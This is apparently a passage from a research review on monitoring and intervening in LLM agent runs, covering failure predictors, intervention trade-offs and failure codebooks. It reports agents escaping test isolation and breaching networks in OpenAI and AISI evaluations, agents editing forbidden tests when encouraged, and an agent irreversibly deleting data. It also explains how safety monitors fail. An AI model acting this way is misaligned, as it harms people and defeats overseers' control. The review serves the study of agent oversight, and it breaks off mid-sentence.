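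Switching models for a particular issue helps less. A program that chose one of seven models for each new issue gained only 0.4 percentage points over always using the best one, and the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 2.9. Always choosing a model that solved the issue, where one existed, would have raised the success rate from the best model's 76.8 percent to 86.8 percent, but chance alone produces a gap of that size when several models try each issue. Handing every failure to a second model gained 6.9 points, but the gain came mainly from having a second attempt and assumed that someone could identify every failure. Nearly half of all the failures were on 64 issues that none of the seven models solved.

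### Can a better monitor recognise bad runs?

Two features of Wang and colleagues' monitor address these objections. It raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, when it has the least evidence. Its training data also included pairs of partial runs, one successful and one failed, taken from the same task at about the same point. The monitor could not rank the runs in each pair correctly from the task's difficulty alone.

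The monitor seems to use information from the run. With the threshold set to stop 5 percent of successful runs by Qwen3.6-27B, it caught 30.5 percent of the failures. It caught 22.8 percent when the agent's recent steps were removed from its input, and 26.3 percent when the task description was removed. However, recent steps can also show that a task is hard, for example when the agent has to search dozens of files.

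Restarting the agent after an alarm gives better evidence. At the monitor's loosest setting, Wang and colleagues let the agent start over on the tasks where it had been stopped. The new attempt succeeded in only about 20 percent of the cases where the original run would have failed, compared with 72.5 percent of those where it would have succeeded. This suggests that most of the failures the monitor caught were probably due to hard tasks, and a minority to bad runs. Restarting hardly raised the success rate because it rescued barely more failing runs than it lost successful ones.

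Stopping a run because the task is hard can still be worthwhile. If an agent fails a task nine times in ten, stopping every attempt saves tokens and loses few successes. But the user could have made that decision before the run started, without running the first 20 steps.

The evidence against monitors has limits too. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed old runs, so they could not observe how an agent would respond to a real intervention. They rebuilt Automata from its published description, although their version matched its published accuracy. Most of their runs were coding tasks. They found that difficulty could produce pooled AUROCs just as high in 10,832 customer-service runs from τ²-Bench, but they did not test how well monitors recognise bad runs there. An early signal too weak to justify stopping a run might still be enough for a lower-stakes use, such as choosing which runs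 a person should read first.

### Repeated runs in a safety test

None of these studies predicted harmful behaviour, but there is some evidence of how it varies between runs. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to run each of 50 scenarios five times, scoring every run from 1 to 10 for the behaviour being tested. Some scenarios produced the behaviour every time and others never did. Scenarios with average scores near the middle of the scale varied most between runs, and a small difference in the conversation could change the result. They found the same pattern across five slightly different versions of each of ten scenarios.

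Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because runs of a scenario that averages 9.5 out of 10 can't differ much. But that limit doesn't explain why so many scenarios were consistent. If every scenario had an even chance of bringing out the behaviour on each run, only about 6 percent of them would give the same result five times in a row.

Bloom's simulated user or the judge, rather than the agent, may have caused some of the differences between runs. The simulated user may be more persuasive in one run than in another. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score the same transcript five times, Claude models almost never changed their scores, but GPT-5 often did.

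A safety monitor can therefore fail in the same way as a monitor of coding agents. If it learns only which scenarios are most provocative, it will have a high pooled AUROC without being able to detect when an agent is about to do harm. This is an inference, which a tester could check by calculating the AUROC within each scenario that produced both harmful and harmless runs.

It also affects how many times to repeat each scenario. If an agent does harm in 20 percent of its attempts at a scenario, there is a 33 percent chance that five runs will all be harmless, so a tester who wants to know whether that scenario is dangerous needs more repeats. To estimate the average rate of harm across many scenarios, it is usually better to use the same runs on new scenarios, provided they take little effort to write.

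### When a new agent departs from the record

A predictor that relies on difficulty is reliable only if the next agent struggles with the same tasks as earlier ones. Suppose earlier versions of the shop's agent nearly always failed 30 of its 100 scenarios, and a new version can handle 12 of those. If a monitor stops all 30 runs and the tester records them as failures, the results won't show the improvement. The opposite error is more serious in a safety test, where a monitor might end a run early because no previous agent did harm in that scenario, and so miss harm the new agent would have done.

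Other agents' results are a good guide when the agents are similar. In the replay study, the two open models' success rates on the same 500 tasks were strongly correlated (0.86). On SWE-rebench, however, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues started Qwen3-Coder with results from the Llama models, which had used different software. It solved 46.1 tasks with 2 million tokens, compared with 52.5 when the program started with no record.

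Prediction is particularly difficult for models stronger than those the predictor was fitted to. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 ways of estimating a model's score on a full benchmark from its results on at most 50 questions and other models' results. When the new models resembled the old ones, a simple formula fitted to past results had 37 percent less error than averaging the results on a random sample of questions. When the new models were better than all the old ones, most of the methods were no better than that average. One method kept a modest advantage by using the sampled questions to correct the errors in its predictions. The study covered single questions rather than agent runs, in which the software around the model can change as well as the model.

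Such changes affect predicted rankings less than predicted scores. Ndzomga predicted agents' results on whole benchmarks from a subset of the tasks. With the best task-selection method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.95 when the record included agents with the same surrounding software, and 0.92 when it did not. The predictions explained 90 percent of the variation in scores in the first case but only 65 percent in the second. Ndzomga recommends a full run after a large jump in ability, since tasks that used to separate the agents may have become too easy.

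Few studies test predictions on an entirely new agent. Ge and colleagues predicted results for new combinations of model and software, but their data already included each model and each piece of software separately. Shi and colleagues left out one agent at a time, so only the test that left out the strongest agent shows how prediction works when a new agent outperforms all the others in the data.

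*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that a few results from a new model improve predictions more than a longer history of old models' results. Its system predicted the benchmark scores of 27 models, each from the results of models released earlier and a few real scores from the new one. With five real scores, the typical error was about half as large as with one, and with ten it was less than a third as large. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the real scores count as predictions with no error, and ten scores could be almost half of those available for a model. The equivalent for a new agent would be to run a random sample of scenarios to the end before letting a monitor stop any others.

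## Does stepping in before the failure improve the outcome?

Intervening improves an agent's results only if it rescues more runs than it spoils. Generic warnings have often done more harm than good, even when the predictor that triggered them seemed accurate, while specific advice has raised success rates by as much as 19 points. In a safety test, an intervention also changes the behaviour the tester wants to observe, so it is easiest to justify when the run could do real damage.

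### Rescued and spoiled runs

Early stopping ends a run, whereas an intervention is meant to save it. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interventions work by running agents on the same tasks with and without them.

Let p be the failure rate without interventions, r the share of those failures that the interventions rescue, and d the share of successes that they spoil. Rescued runs add p × r to the success rate and spoiled runs subtract (1 − p) × d, so:

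change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The gains and losses cancel out when p × r = (1 − p) × d. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (r + d) = d, so the break-even failure rate is:

p = d ÷ (r + d)

Interventions help only if the agent fails more often than this.

Suppose warnings rescue 40 percent of the shop agent's failures (r) and spoil 10 percent of its successes (d). The threshold is 0.1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1), or a 20 percent failure rate. If the agent fails 30 of 100 runs, the warnings rescue 12 and spoil 7, for a net gain of 5. If an improved agent fails only 10, the same warnings rescue 4 and spoil 9, for a net loss of 5. The shop would therefore have to recheck its warnings after every upgrade, which can also change r and d.

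### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as a critic that predicts at each step whether the run will fail. On tasks it had not seen in training, its AUROC was 0.94. When the predicted risk passed 60 percent, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning that began "The LLM critic model predicts this action may lead to task failure." It could intervene up to three times per run. Vasudev and colleagues tested four variants, using each method with the critic's raw confidence and with a version corrected for overconfidence.

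Three agents were tested on 100 HotPotQA questions (which require combining several facts), 30 GAIA tasks and 202 ALFWorld tasks (household tasks in a text-based simulation). The table gives average success rates.

| Benchmark | Agent | No intervention | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
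| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No intervention variant beat the unaided agent on HotPotQA or GAIA, and even the best one lowered MiniMax's score by about 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. The largest gain was Qwen's 2.8 points on ALFWorld, which is close to the smallest effect the test could detect. A high failure rate did not guarantee a gain, since Qwen failed 81 percent of the GAIA tasks and still did worse with interventions.

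In one pass over HotPotQA, Qwen answered 58 of the 100 questions correctly on its own. The interventions corrected seven of its 42 failures but turned 11 of its 58 successes into failures. At those rates, intervening improves the score only if Qwen would otherwise fail more than 53 percent of the time. Its failure rate without interventions was 42 percent, so its score fell by four points.

The critic raised far too many alarms, which can happen even with a high AUROC. In that same pass, the system intervened at least three times on 78 questions, so it must have interrupted at least 36 runs that would have succeeded. The 0.94 AUROC also pools steps from just 21 tasks, so it may partly reflect task difficulty, the problem that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues identified.

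Changing the alarm threshold did not solve the problem. At the best setting, Qwen still scored 3 points lower on HotPotQA than it did without interventions. The success rate was 57 percent with no interventions, 51 percent with the critic's interventions, and 49 percent with interventions at random steps, about as often as the critic's.

Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. When asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen had the answer immediately. The critic raised an alarm, so the agent ran a search, which set off another alarm, and the agent eventually ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax left 3.3 percent of the HotPotQA questions unanswered without interventions and 46.1 percent with them. Allowing interventions only after step 5 reduced the harm to Qwen on HotPotQA, but a similar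 rule on ALFWorld also removed the gains from intervening.

### What a 50-task pilot can predict

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating p, r and d on 50 to 100 tasks before using an intervention. In their own pilot, Qwen attempted 50 ALFWorld tasks and failed about 89 percent of the time. The interventions rescued about 12 percent of the failures and spoiled about 56 percent of the successes, so:

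threshold = 0.56 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56) = 82 percent

change = 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 4.5 points

The failure rate was above the threshold, so the formula predicted a small gain. The measured gain in the pilot was 4.7 points, but this doesn't independently support the formula, because both are calculated from the same rescued and spoiled runs. The full test on 202 tasks is better evidence. Qwen failed 94 percent of those tasks, so with the pilot's values for r and d it should have gained about 8 points. It did improve, as in the pilot, but only by 1.1 to 2.8 points, depending on the variant.

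The pilot's 50 tasks are too few to confirm a gain of a few percentage points, though they are enough to reveal a large drop like MiniMax's. The published percentages are consistent with 150 pairs of runs, three for each task, in which intervention turned 16 failures into successes and nine successes into failures. If the interventions had no net effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 23 percent of the time.

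An appendix table for HotPotQA and GAIA lists more rescued than spoiled runs for Qwen and GLM, which contradicts the drop in their scores in the main results. The published counts should therefore also be read with caution.

### Why perfect prediction would have added little

A perfect predictor would intervene only in runs that were going to fail, so d would be zero and the gain would be p × r. Vasudev and colleagues estimate this maximum gain on HotPotQA at 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Qwen failed 43 percent of the questions, so a gain of 7.7 points means that undoing its steps rescued only about 18 percent of its failures, and better prediction could not rescue the rest.

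By comparison, running each question twice and always keeping the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11 points. That requires a second full run and a reliable way to tell which result is better. When two runs of the same question disagreed, the critic picked the right one in 7 of 11 cases with GLM but only 2 of 8 with Qwen.

The ceiling of 4 to 8 points applies to one intervention, undoing a step and letting the agent try again. A method that turns more failures into successes would have a higher ceiling.

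### Later systems with larger gains

The content of the advice makes a large difference. *RIPPLE* (2026) compared different messages inserted at the same point in the same coding runs. Compared with no message, a specific diagnosis of the problem raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points, a generic message of the same length raised it by 2.2 points, and advice that pointed in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2 points. The fixed warning in *The Intervention Paradox* was generic, which may explain why it rescued so few runs. More detailed feedback can also make results worse. When Vasudev and colleagues had the agent's own model write an explanation to go with the alarm, MiniMax's score on HotPotQA fell from 36.7 to 24.7 percent. Qwen's rose from 49.7 to 54.0 percent but stayed below its unaided score.

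Advice also has to arrive in time. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed command-line runs. In half of them, the agent had made its decisive mistake by step 7. The runs typically could no longer be saved by about step 12, but the first visible sign of failure came at about step 16. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a small model to check each action before the agent carries it out. The model can allow the action, hold it back and suggest a correction, or pause the run to ask a person.

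With Qwen3-Coder as the agent, this raised the number of solved tasks from 15 to 22 out of 50 and increased token use by about half. A rival system, SWE-PRM, gave feedback every five steps and lowered the number of solved tasks to 10. The next table applies the formula to these results and to two other systems.

| System | Failure rate without it | Failures rescued | Successes spoiled | Threshold | Change |
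|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-PRM, as tested by Zhao and colleagues | 70% | 1 of 35 | 6 of 15 | 93% | −10 points |
| Zhao and colleagues | 70% | 8 of 35 | 1 of 15 | 23% | +14 points |
| *TwinCheck* (2026) | 53% | 37 of 171 | 0 of 149 | 0% | +12 points |
| Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* | 30% | 11 of 89 | 2 of 211 | 7% | +3 points |

The first two rows cover the same 50 tasks and the same agent, but one system is worth using only when the failure rate is above 93 percent, while the threshold for the other is 23 percent. The exact numbers are sensitive to small changes. When Zhao and colleagues tried a technical shortcut that changed 13 of 896 checked decisions, the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18.

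When a predictor is used to trigger interventions, it matters more that it rarely interrupts good runs than that it ranks all runs well. *TwinCheck* describes a checker that replaces some of an agent's proposed actions. Its AUROC was only 0.76, compared with 0.94 for the critic that made MiniMax perform worse. But the checker intervened in just 71 of 320 runs, all of which would otherwise have failed, and 37 of them then succeeded.

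Xiao and colleagues measured the harm to healthy runs by copying ALFWorld runs partway through and continuing each with and without the intervention. The intervention only made the agent look at its surroundings again, but doing this immediately turned six of 93 runs that would have succeeded into failures. Their selective system gained three points overall by intervening mainly when the agent had received outdated information. The researchers had introduced the outdated information themselves, so the gain may be smaller in ordinary use.

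In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) reported the largest improvement. They restarted 1,864 runs from every step with each of four kinds of help, producing about 82,000 alternative endings. The measures of uncertainty that best detected failing runs were not the best at finding the step where help would work. Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor to predict how much the final score would change if help were given at each step, and limited how many successful runs it could disturb. The help came from an adviser that read the run so far along with notes on common failures.

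Using the monitor during runs raised the success rate by an average of 6.9 points across six combinations of agent and benchmark. The gains ranged from 1.1 to 18.6 points. The largest was on ALFWorld, where Qwen3.6-35B went from 52.5 to 71.1 percent, so the monitor must have rescued at least 39 percent of the runs that would otherwise have failed. But advising that agent once in every run, without a monitor, raised its success rate to 69.0 percent, so most of the gain came from the advice rather than from choosing when to give it. The monitor mattered more on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, where advising Qwen in every run lowered its success rate by 9.9 points. Li and colleagues note that building such a monitor takes a lot of computation because it needs new reruns for each benchmark, agent and type of help.

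Agents often do worse when interventions are frequent. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) reports that one controller lowered the overall score by 0.07 when it intervened at 93 percent of opportunities, and raised it by 0.03 when a stopping rule cut that rate to 23 percent. In *AgentTether* (2026), interventions helped 13 banking tasks and hurt three. The helped tasks averaged 11 interventions each and the hurt tasks averaged 29, although difficult runs may attract more interventions. A visible mistake is also not always a reason to step in, because agents can recover from errors by themselves, which is the subject of *When to Intervene?* (2026).

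### How an intervention changes a safety test

Nearly all of these studies measured task completion, so their relevance to safety testing is largely inferred. The simplest concern is that once a monitor reminds the shop's agent of the refund policy, the run no longer shows what the agent would have done alone. The reminder might also reveal to the agent that someone is watching.

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a message during a run can change how often an agent breaks the rules. In the experiment, Qwen3.5 Flash worked on coding problems, some with tests that contradicted each other. The agent could report the contradiction but was not allowed to edit the tests. After each failed attempt, the software randomly sent either a neutral note or a message encouraging the agent to edit the tests. The encouragement raised the violation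 rate by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points when only one attempt remained. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the effect of timing is less certain than the effect of the message. A warning against cheating would presumably lower the rate.

Sawarni and colleagues also had a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, review randomly chosen tool calls by GPT-5 nano on τ-bench's shop tasks. Luna could replace a call or ask the customer for more information, and its reviews raised the success rate. A tester who credited the added successes to GPT-5 nano would overstate its ability.

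If the shop plans to use a monitor with real customers, it makes sense to test the agent with the monitor switched on. The monitor will sometimes miss a mistake, so the shop should also test the agent alone and report the two results separately.

The formula also applies to harm, with p as the rate of harmful runs and d as the share of harmless runs that the intervention makes harmful. When an agent does harm in 1 percent of runs and the intervention prevents half of these cases, the intervention reduces harm overall only if it causes harm in less than about 0.5 percent of the other runs. A test of a few hundred runs could not establish such a low rate with much confidence.

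As with early stopping, ending a run at the first sign of harm hides how far the agent would have gone. In a fully simulated environment such as Petri's, the agent can't harm real people, so the tester can let the run continue.

### When a test can do real damage

The case for stepping in is much stronger when an agent can reach real systems. In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) proposed a monitor that stops unsafe tests on the open internet and logs suspicious behaviour for people to examine. They tried it on AutoGPT, an early agent.

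When a run could cause damage, the decision to stop it depends on the size of that damage as well as the chance of failure. If stopping wastes a $2 run and continuing could cause $10,000 of damage, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of damage is above one in 5,000. That is far below the 82 percent threshold for improving task completion in the ALFWorld pilot. A monitor with such a low threshold would stop many harmless runs, so it is better to isolate the test environment first and use the monitor as a backup.

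Isolation can fail, as it did in a July 2026 incident described in OpenAI's technical report. During internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity weeks earlier, on June 27. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but those on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. Stopping it might not have prevented the later breach, but it would have given OpenAI time to investigate how the agents were moving through the network.

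The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was testing agents' hacking ability and had given them access to the open internet with some safety filters switched off. In 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agents' attempts against real people and organisations failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

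That activity began on July 25, but AISI detected it only on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers. AISI then contained the incident within about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. Most of the delay was in noticing the problem, so closer monitoring of the agents' network traffic would have helped much more than a faster way to stop runs.

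## What can be learned only after a run has failed?

A finished run shows whether an early mistake mattered, whether the agent corrected it, and what damage the agent did along the way. A monitor has to decide whether to intervene without this information. Testers use the full record to sort failures into types and to look for the step where each run went wrong. Their broad labels are fairly reliable, but specific ones are much less reliable. A convincing explanation of one failure also often doesn't predict the next.

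### Building a codebook of failure types

A codebook lists failure types and defines each one. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected descriptions of failures from earlier research and merged them into seven types, including planning errors, false assumptions and forgotten constraints. A run can show several types of failure. People labelled a small set of runs to check the definitions, and then a model judge labelled the rest.

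An earlier codebook, MAST (2025), covers teams of agents. Its labels, such as "step repetition" and "incorrect verification", describe what went wrong on the surface and can reveal little about the cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the analysis of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, applies "incorrect verification" to 44 runs that began to go wrong in five different ways: 16 with a bad decision, 16 with an invented fact, six with a garbled handover between agents, four with a misread result and two with faulty instructions. Improving the final check might help in all 44, but the check would have to look for something different in each group.

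Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed codebook in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, with 88 categories in ten families, such as planning, reasoning and memory. They fixed the list before labelling anything, and ten of the categories never occurred. People marked which steps were wrong, and a model judge then assigned a category to each of 6,967 mistakes.

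To find out whether such labels mean anything, researchers have two people or models label the same runs separately. Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is very common. Suppose two judges sort 100 of the shop's failed runs into "gave in to pressure" and "miscounted the days", and each uses the first label 80 times. They would agree on about 68 runs by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

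kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the judges agree on 84 runs, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The next table gives the values Rahman and colleagues report.

| Question | Who answered it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the run contain a mistake? | Two people | 0.77 |
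| Which step was the first mistake? | Two people | 0.73 |
| Was the mistake early, in the middle or late? | Two models | 0.81 |
| Which of the ten families does it belong to? | Two models | 0.66 |
| Is it a new error or the result of an earlier one? | Two models | 0.64 |
| Which exact category does it belong to? | Two models | 0.30 |

The models agreed poorly on exact categories, so Rahman and colleagues base their conclusions on the broader labels. A tester who reports that one narrow category caused 12 percent of failures may get a very different figure with another judge.

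Wang, Bai and colleagues report a kappa of 0.61 between human annotators and 0.84 between the annotators and the judge, based on only 40 runs. Oddly, the judge agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other, possibly because its labels were compared with labels the annotators had already discussed and settled.

### Two definitions of collapse

Which runs count as failures can depend on the definition, even when the failure sounds obvious. A run collapses when it breaks down into incoherent or repetitive behaviour and does not recover. To count collapses, a tester needs a rule that two people would apply in the same way.

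Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, propose a rule for what they call meltdown, based on how varied the agent's recent tool calls are. Let p(i) be the share of the last five calls that used tool i. The entropy of those calls is:

H = −(sum over all tools of p(i) × log₂ p(i))

H is 0 if all five calls use the same tool and 2.32 if they use five different ones. The rule reports a meltdown when H is above 1.711 and higher than it was five calls earlier.

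Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a much narrower rule in *Agent MechSuits*. They altered models' internal activity to prevent harmful actions and wanted to know how often this ruined the output. Their judge counts output as collapsed only if the agent falls into a repetition loop, writing the same sentence or phrase at least three times with little or no change, or if the output breaks off in the middle of a sentence and no later step contains a complete one. They instruct the judge to ignore contradictions and incoherence.

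The two rules can produce opposite results for the same run. In the invented runs below, one agent handles the kettle correctly, while the other gets stuck and writes "Let me check the order again" before every call.

| | Agent that succeeds | Agent that gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Calls 1–5 | Order, order, policy, order, policy | Order, five times |
| Entropy after call 5 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Calls 6–10 | Account, order, policy, calendar, credit | Order, five times |
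| Entropy after call 10 | 2.32 | 0 |
| Entropy rule | Meltdown | No meltdown |
| Judge's rule | No collapse | Collapse |

The entropy rule is wrong about both runs. The entropy of five calls can exceed 1.711 only if they use at least four different tools, which can easily happen in ordinary work. Khanal and colleagues write that an agent's entropy exceeds the threshold when it calls one tool repeatedly, but by their own formula this repetition lowers the entropy. Their test software also stopped any run that made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps, so the simplest loops ended early.

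This casts doubt on the paper's most surprising result. On the longest tasks, the rule flagged meltdowns in 19 percent of runs by DeepSeek V3 and 13 percent by MiniMax M2.5, the two models with the best scores, compared with at most 4 percent for the other eight. Khanal and colleagues think that strong models try ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control. A simpler explanation is that strong models use a wider range of tools. The paper's results can't show which explanation is right, because its table of the detector's precision and recall is blank until the manual labelling is done.

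The judge's rule wrongly flags fewer agents but misses an agent that contradicts itself or invents tool results in new words each time. The entropy rule could also miss agents that become too rigid. In *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), agents explored simulated worlds to work out hidden rules. They often became locked into their first ideas, and their wording became more predictable over most of the run.

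A more useful rule might count a run as collapsed if, from some step until the end, the agent only repeats calls that have already failed or contradicts results it has already seen. A tester can apply this rule only to a finished run, because an agent that looks stuck at step 20 may recover at step 25.

### Looking for the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues had annotators look for the first mistake in 2,518 runs of software repair, command-line work and biological data analysis. A step counted as a mistake only if the agent committed to something rather than just reading information, the choice was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and it led away from a solution. The shop's agent makes a mistake, for example, if it reads that the kettle was bought forty days ago and pays the card refund anyway. Relying on a wrong date from the database would not count as the agent's mistake,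 even though the run still fails.

| | Annotators found a first mistake | They found none |
|---|---|---|
| Agent solved the task | 343 runs | About 810 runs |
| Agent failed the task | About 780 runs | 588 runs |

The agent failed 69.5 percent of the runs that contained a mistake, and Rahman and colleagues say that when it failed, it never recovered from the mistake. But it also failed about 42 percent of the runs in which the annotators found no mistake. These failures make up 43 percent of the total, and Rahman and colleagues think the problems in them built up gradually. Searching for the decisive step therefore leaves a large share of failures unexplained.

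After making a mistake, agents still solved 72 percent of software repairs but only 19 percent of command-line tasks. Rahman and colleagues suggest that failing tests and error messages correct an agent repairing software even when it doesn't realise that it went wrong. Agents recovered about as often whether or not they had noticed the mistake. The rate was 76 percent in both cases for software repair, and for command-line tasks it was 18 percent when they had noticed and 16 percent when they hadn't. Rahman and colleagues treat these comparisons as tentative.

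Developers can also use the full record to separate causes from symptoms. Faulty actions, such as commands that the system rejects, made up 45 percent of all mistakes but only 24 percent of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35 percent of all mistakes and 46 percent of first mistakes. A developer who fixes the most common type of error may therefore leave its cause in place.

Mistakes also come in clusters. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong one. In command-line work, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent. One error can lead to another, but some of this gap would appear even if errors never caused further errors, because agents make more mistakes on harder tasks.

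The end of a run is a poor guide to whether it failed. The last step looked correct in about 84 percent of failed software and command-line runs, or roughly 70 percent if we exclude runs in which the annotators found no mistake in any step. A tester who reads only the last message will therefore often be misled.

Rahman and colleagues also searched the runs for unsafe actions, including runs in which the agent solved its task. In one run that was scored as a success, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The search found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and 75 percent were irreversible. A scan for suspicious commands would have missed 77 percent of these actions, and 54 percent were in steps that the annotators had labelled correct. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 of the successful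 runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, which a safety tester who read only the failed runs would have missed.

### Why early mistakes are weak warnings

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, in the 88 runs where this could be measured, the median fault came 18 percent of the way through and the visible failure came much later. The measured early signals barely distinguish bad runs from good ones on the same task, so a monitor may not be able to use them to catch such faults in time.

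The labels from Rahman and colleagues help explain why. A perfect detector would flag every run that contains a labelled mistake at any step, and no others. For a yes-or-no signal, AUROC is the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged.

| | Software repair | Command-line work |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that contain a mistake | 50% | 57% |
| Successful runs that contain a mistake | 44% | 23% |
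| AUROC of the perfect detector | 0.53 | 0.67 |

In software repair, even knowing perfectly whether the agent made a mistake is hardly better than guessing for predicting whether the run will fail. Many mistakes do no lasting harm, and half of the failures contain no labelled mistake. A monitor would have to predict which mistakes the agent will recover from, and that depends partly on what the agent later observes in its environment.

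Evidence against a mistake can also appear only after the agent has made it. Most of the 95 runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* contained such evidence before they failed, but only 32 contained it when the agent made the error. In the other runs, about two thirds of the total, even a monitor that had read everything up to that point would have found nothing to contradict the agent.

Studying only failed runs makes early faults look more informative than they are. For example, if 80 percent of failed runs start with a poor plan, but so do 80 percent of successful runs, a poor plan doesn't help predict failure. The 95 runs all failed, so they can't show how often agents succeed despite the same faults.

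People who work backwards from a wrong answer also tend to place the origin of the failure nearer the start of the run, because they can usually find an earlier decision that contributed to it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* looks for the earliest fault whose effects reached the failure. People who had labelled the same runs looked for the step that would have prevented the failure if corrected. The two labels matched exactly in 40 of 88 runs, and the fault came before the human label in 37 and after it in 11. Rahman and colleagues used a different definition and studied failed software repairs, where they put the median first mistake at step 14, in runs with a median length of 23 steps. How early failures begin therefore depends on the tasks and on what the annotator is asked to find.

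### How judge errors change the results

A single instance of Claude labelled all 95 runs, and no person checked a sample of its labels. Rahman and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about relying on a model for this. They asked six models to find the first mistake in each run. The best model picked the exact step in 26.8 percent of the software repairs and 32.3 percent of the command-line runs. Allowing an error of up to three steps raised the best results to 49 and 54 percent. The six included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so newer models may do better.

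Deciding whether a run contains any mistake is easier, but the result can still depend mostly on which model is the judge. Of 600 software runs, 306 (51 percent) contained a mistake. GPT-5.5's error rates imply that it flagged about 412 (69 percent), while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 147 (24 percent). A tester who changed judges between two versions of an agent could mistake this difference for a large change in the agent.

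A judge can also score high while adding little. On command-line runs, the best judge scored 88 percent on F1, which combines precision and recall. Flagging every run without reading it would score 86 percent, because 75 percent of those runs contained a mistake.

Human labels have their own weaknesses. When annotators reviewed the scientific runs, their screen showed the correct answer, the agent's answer and a model's suggestions about where the mistake was. They had instructions to check every step themselves. But knowing the outcome makes it harder to judge a decision only on the information the agent had at the time, and two annotators may agree because they saw the same suggestion.

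People may also label a failure with the wrong cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a widely used set of failed runs in which people had named the agent responsible for each failure. In 26 of the 58 runs (45 percent) in one part of the set, the model provider's content filter blocked a request, which crashed the program that coordinated the agents. In 25 of those, the test software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. People had blamed the coordinating agent in four of the 25 and another agent in the other 21. Some of these runs may have been going wrong before the crash, but their final answers are not reliable evidence about the agents. A simple text search found the crashes, so it makes sense to search for software errors before asking anyone why the agent failed.

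Training can make a judge better at this job. Rahman and colleagues trained a small open model, Scout, on their labels and used it to choose the best of several finished attempts at each task. This raised the success rate from 81.8 to 90.2 percent on command-line tasks, with five attempts per task, and from 75.6 to 78.0 percent on software repairs, with about three. The improvement requires more compute because every task must be run to completion several times.

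### Turning an explanation into a prediction

Reading a trajectory more carefully can't prove that a step caused the failure. To test whether it did, testers can restart the run from different points, as Shen and colleagues did, or use their explanation of the failure to predict what the agent will do in a new scenario.

ProbeAgent, built by Huang and colleagues, automates this check. For each failure, a model writes an explanation that identifies the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where it happened, what triggered it and the action that would have corrected it. The system then builds sibling scenarios that keep the trigger but change the subject, the data or the form of the answer. It runs the same agent on each sibling, and a judge decides whether the error has recurred.

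Suppose the agent granted the kettle refund because it gives in when the customer insists. If it then fails a sibling test because it miscounts the days, it has made a different error.

Huang and colleagues proposed 239 explanations and had the budget to start testing 119 of them. The results were:

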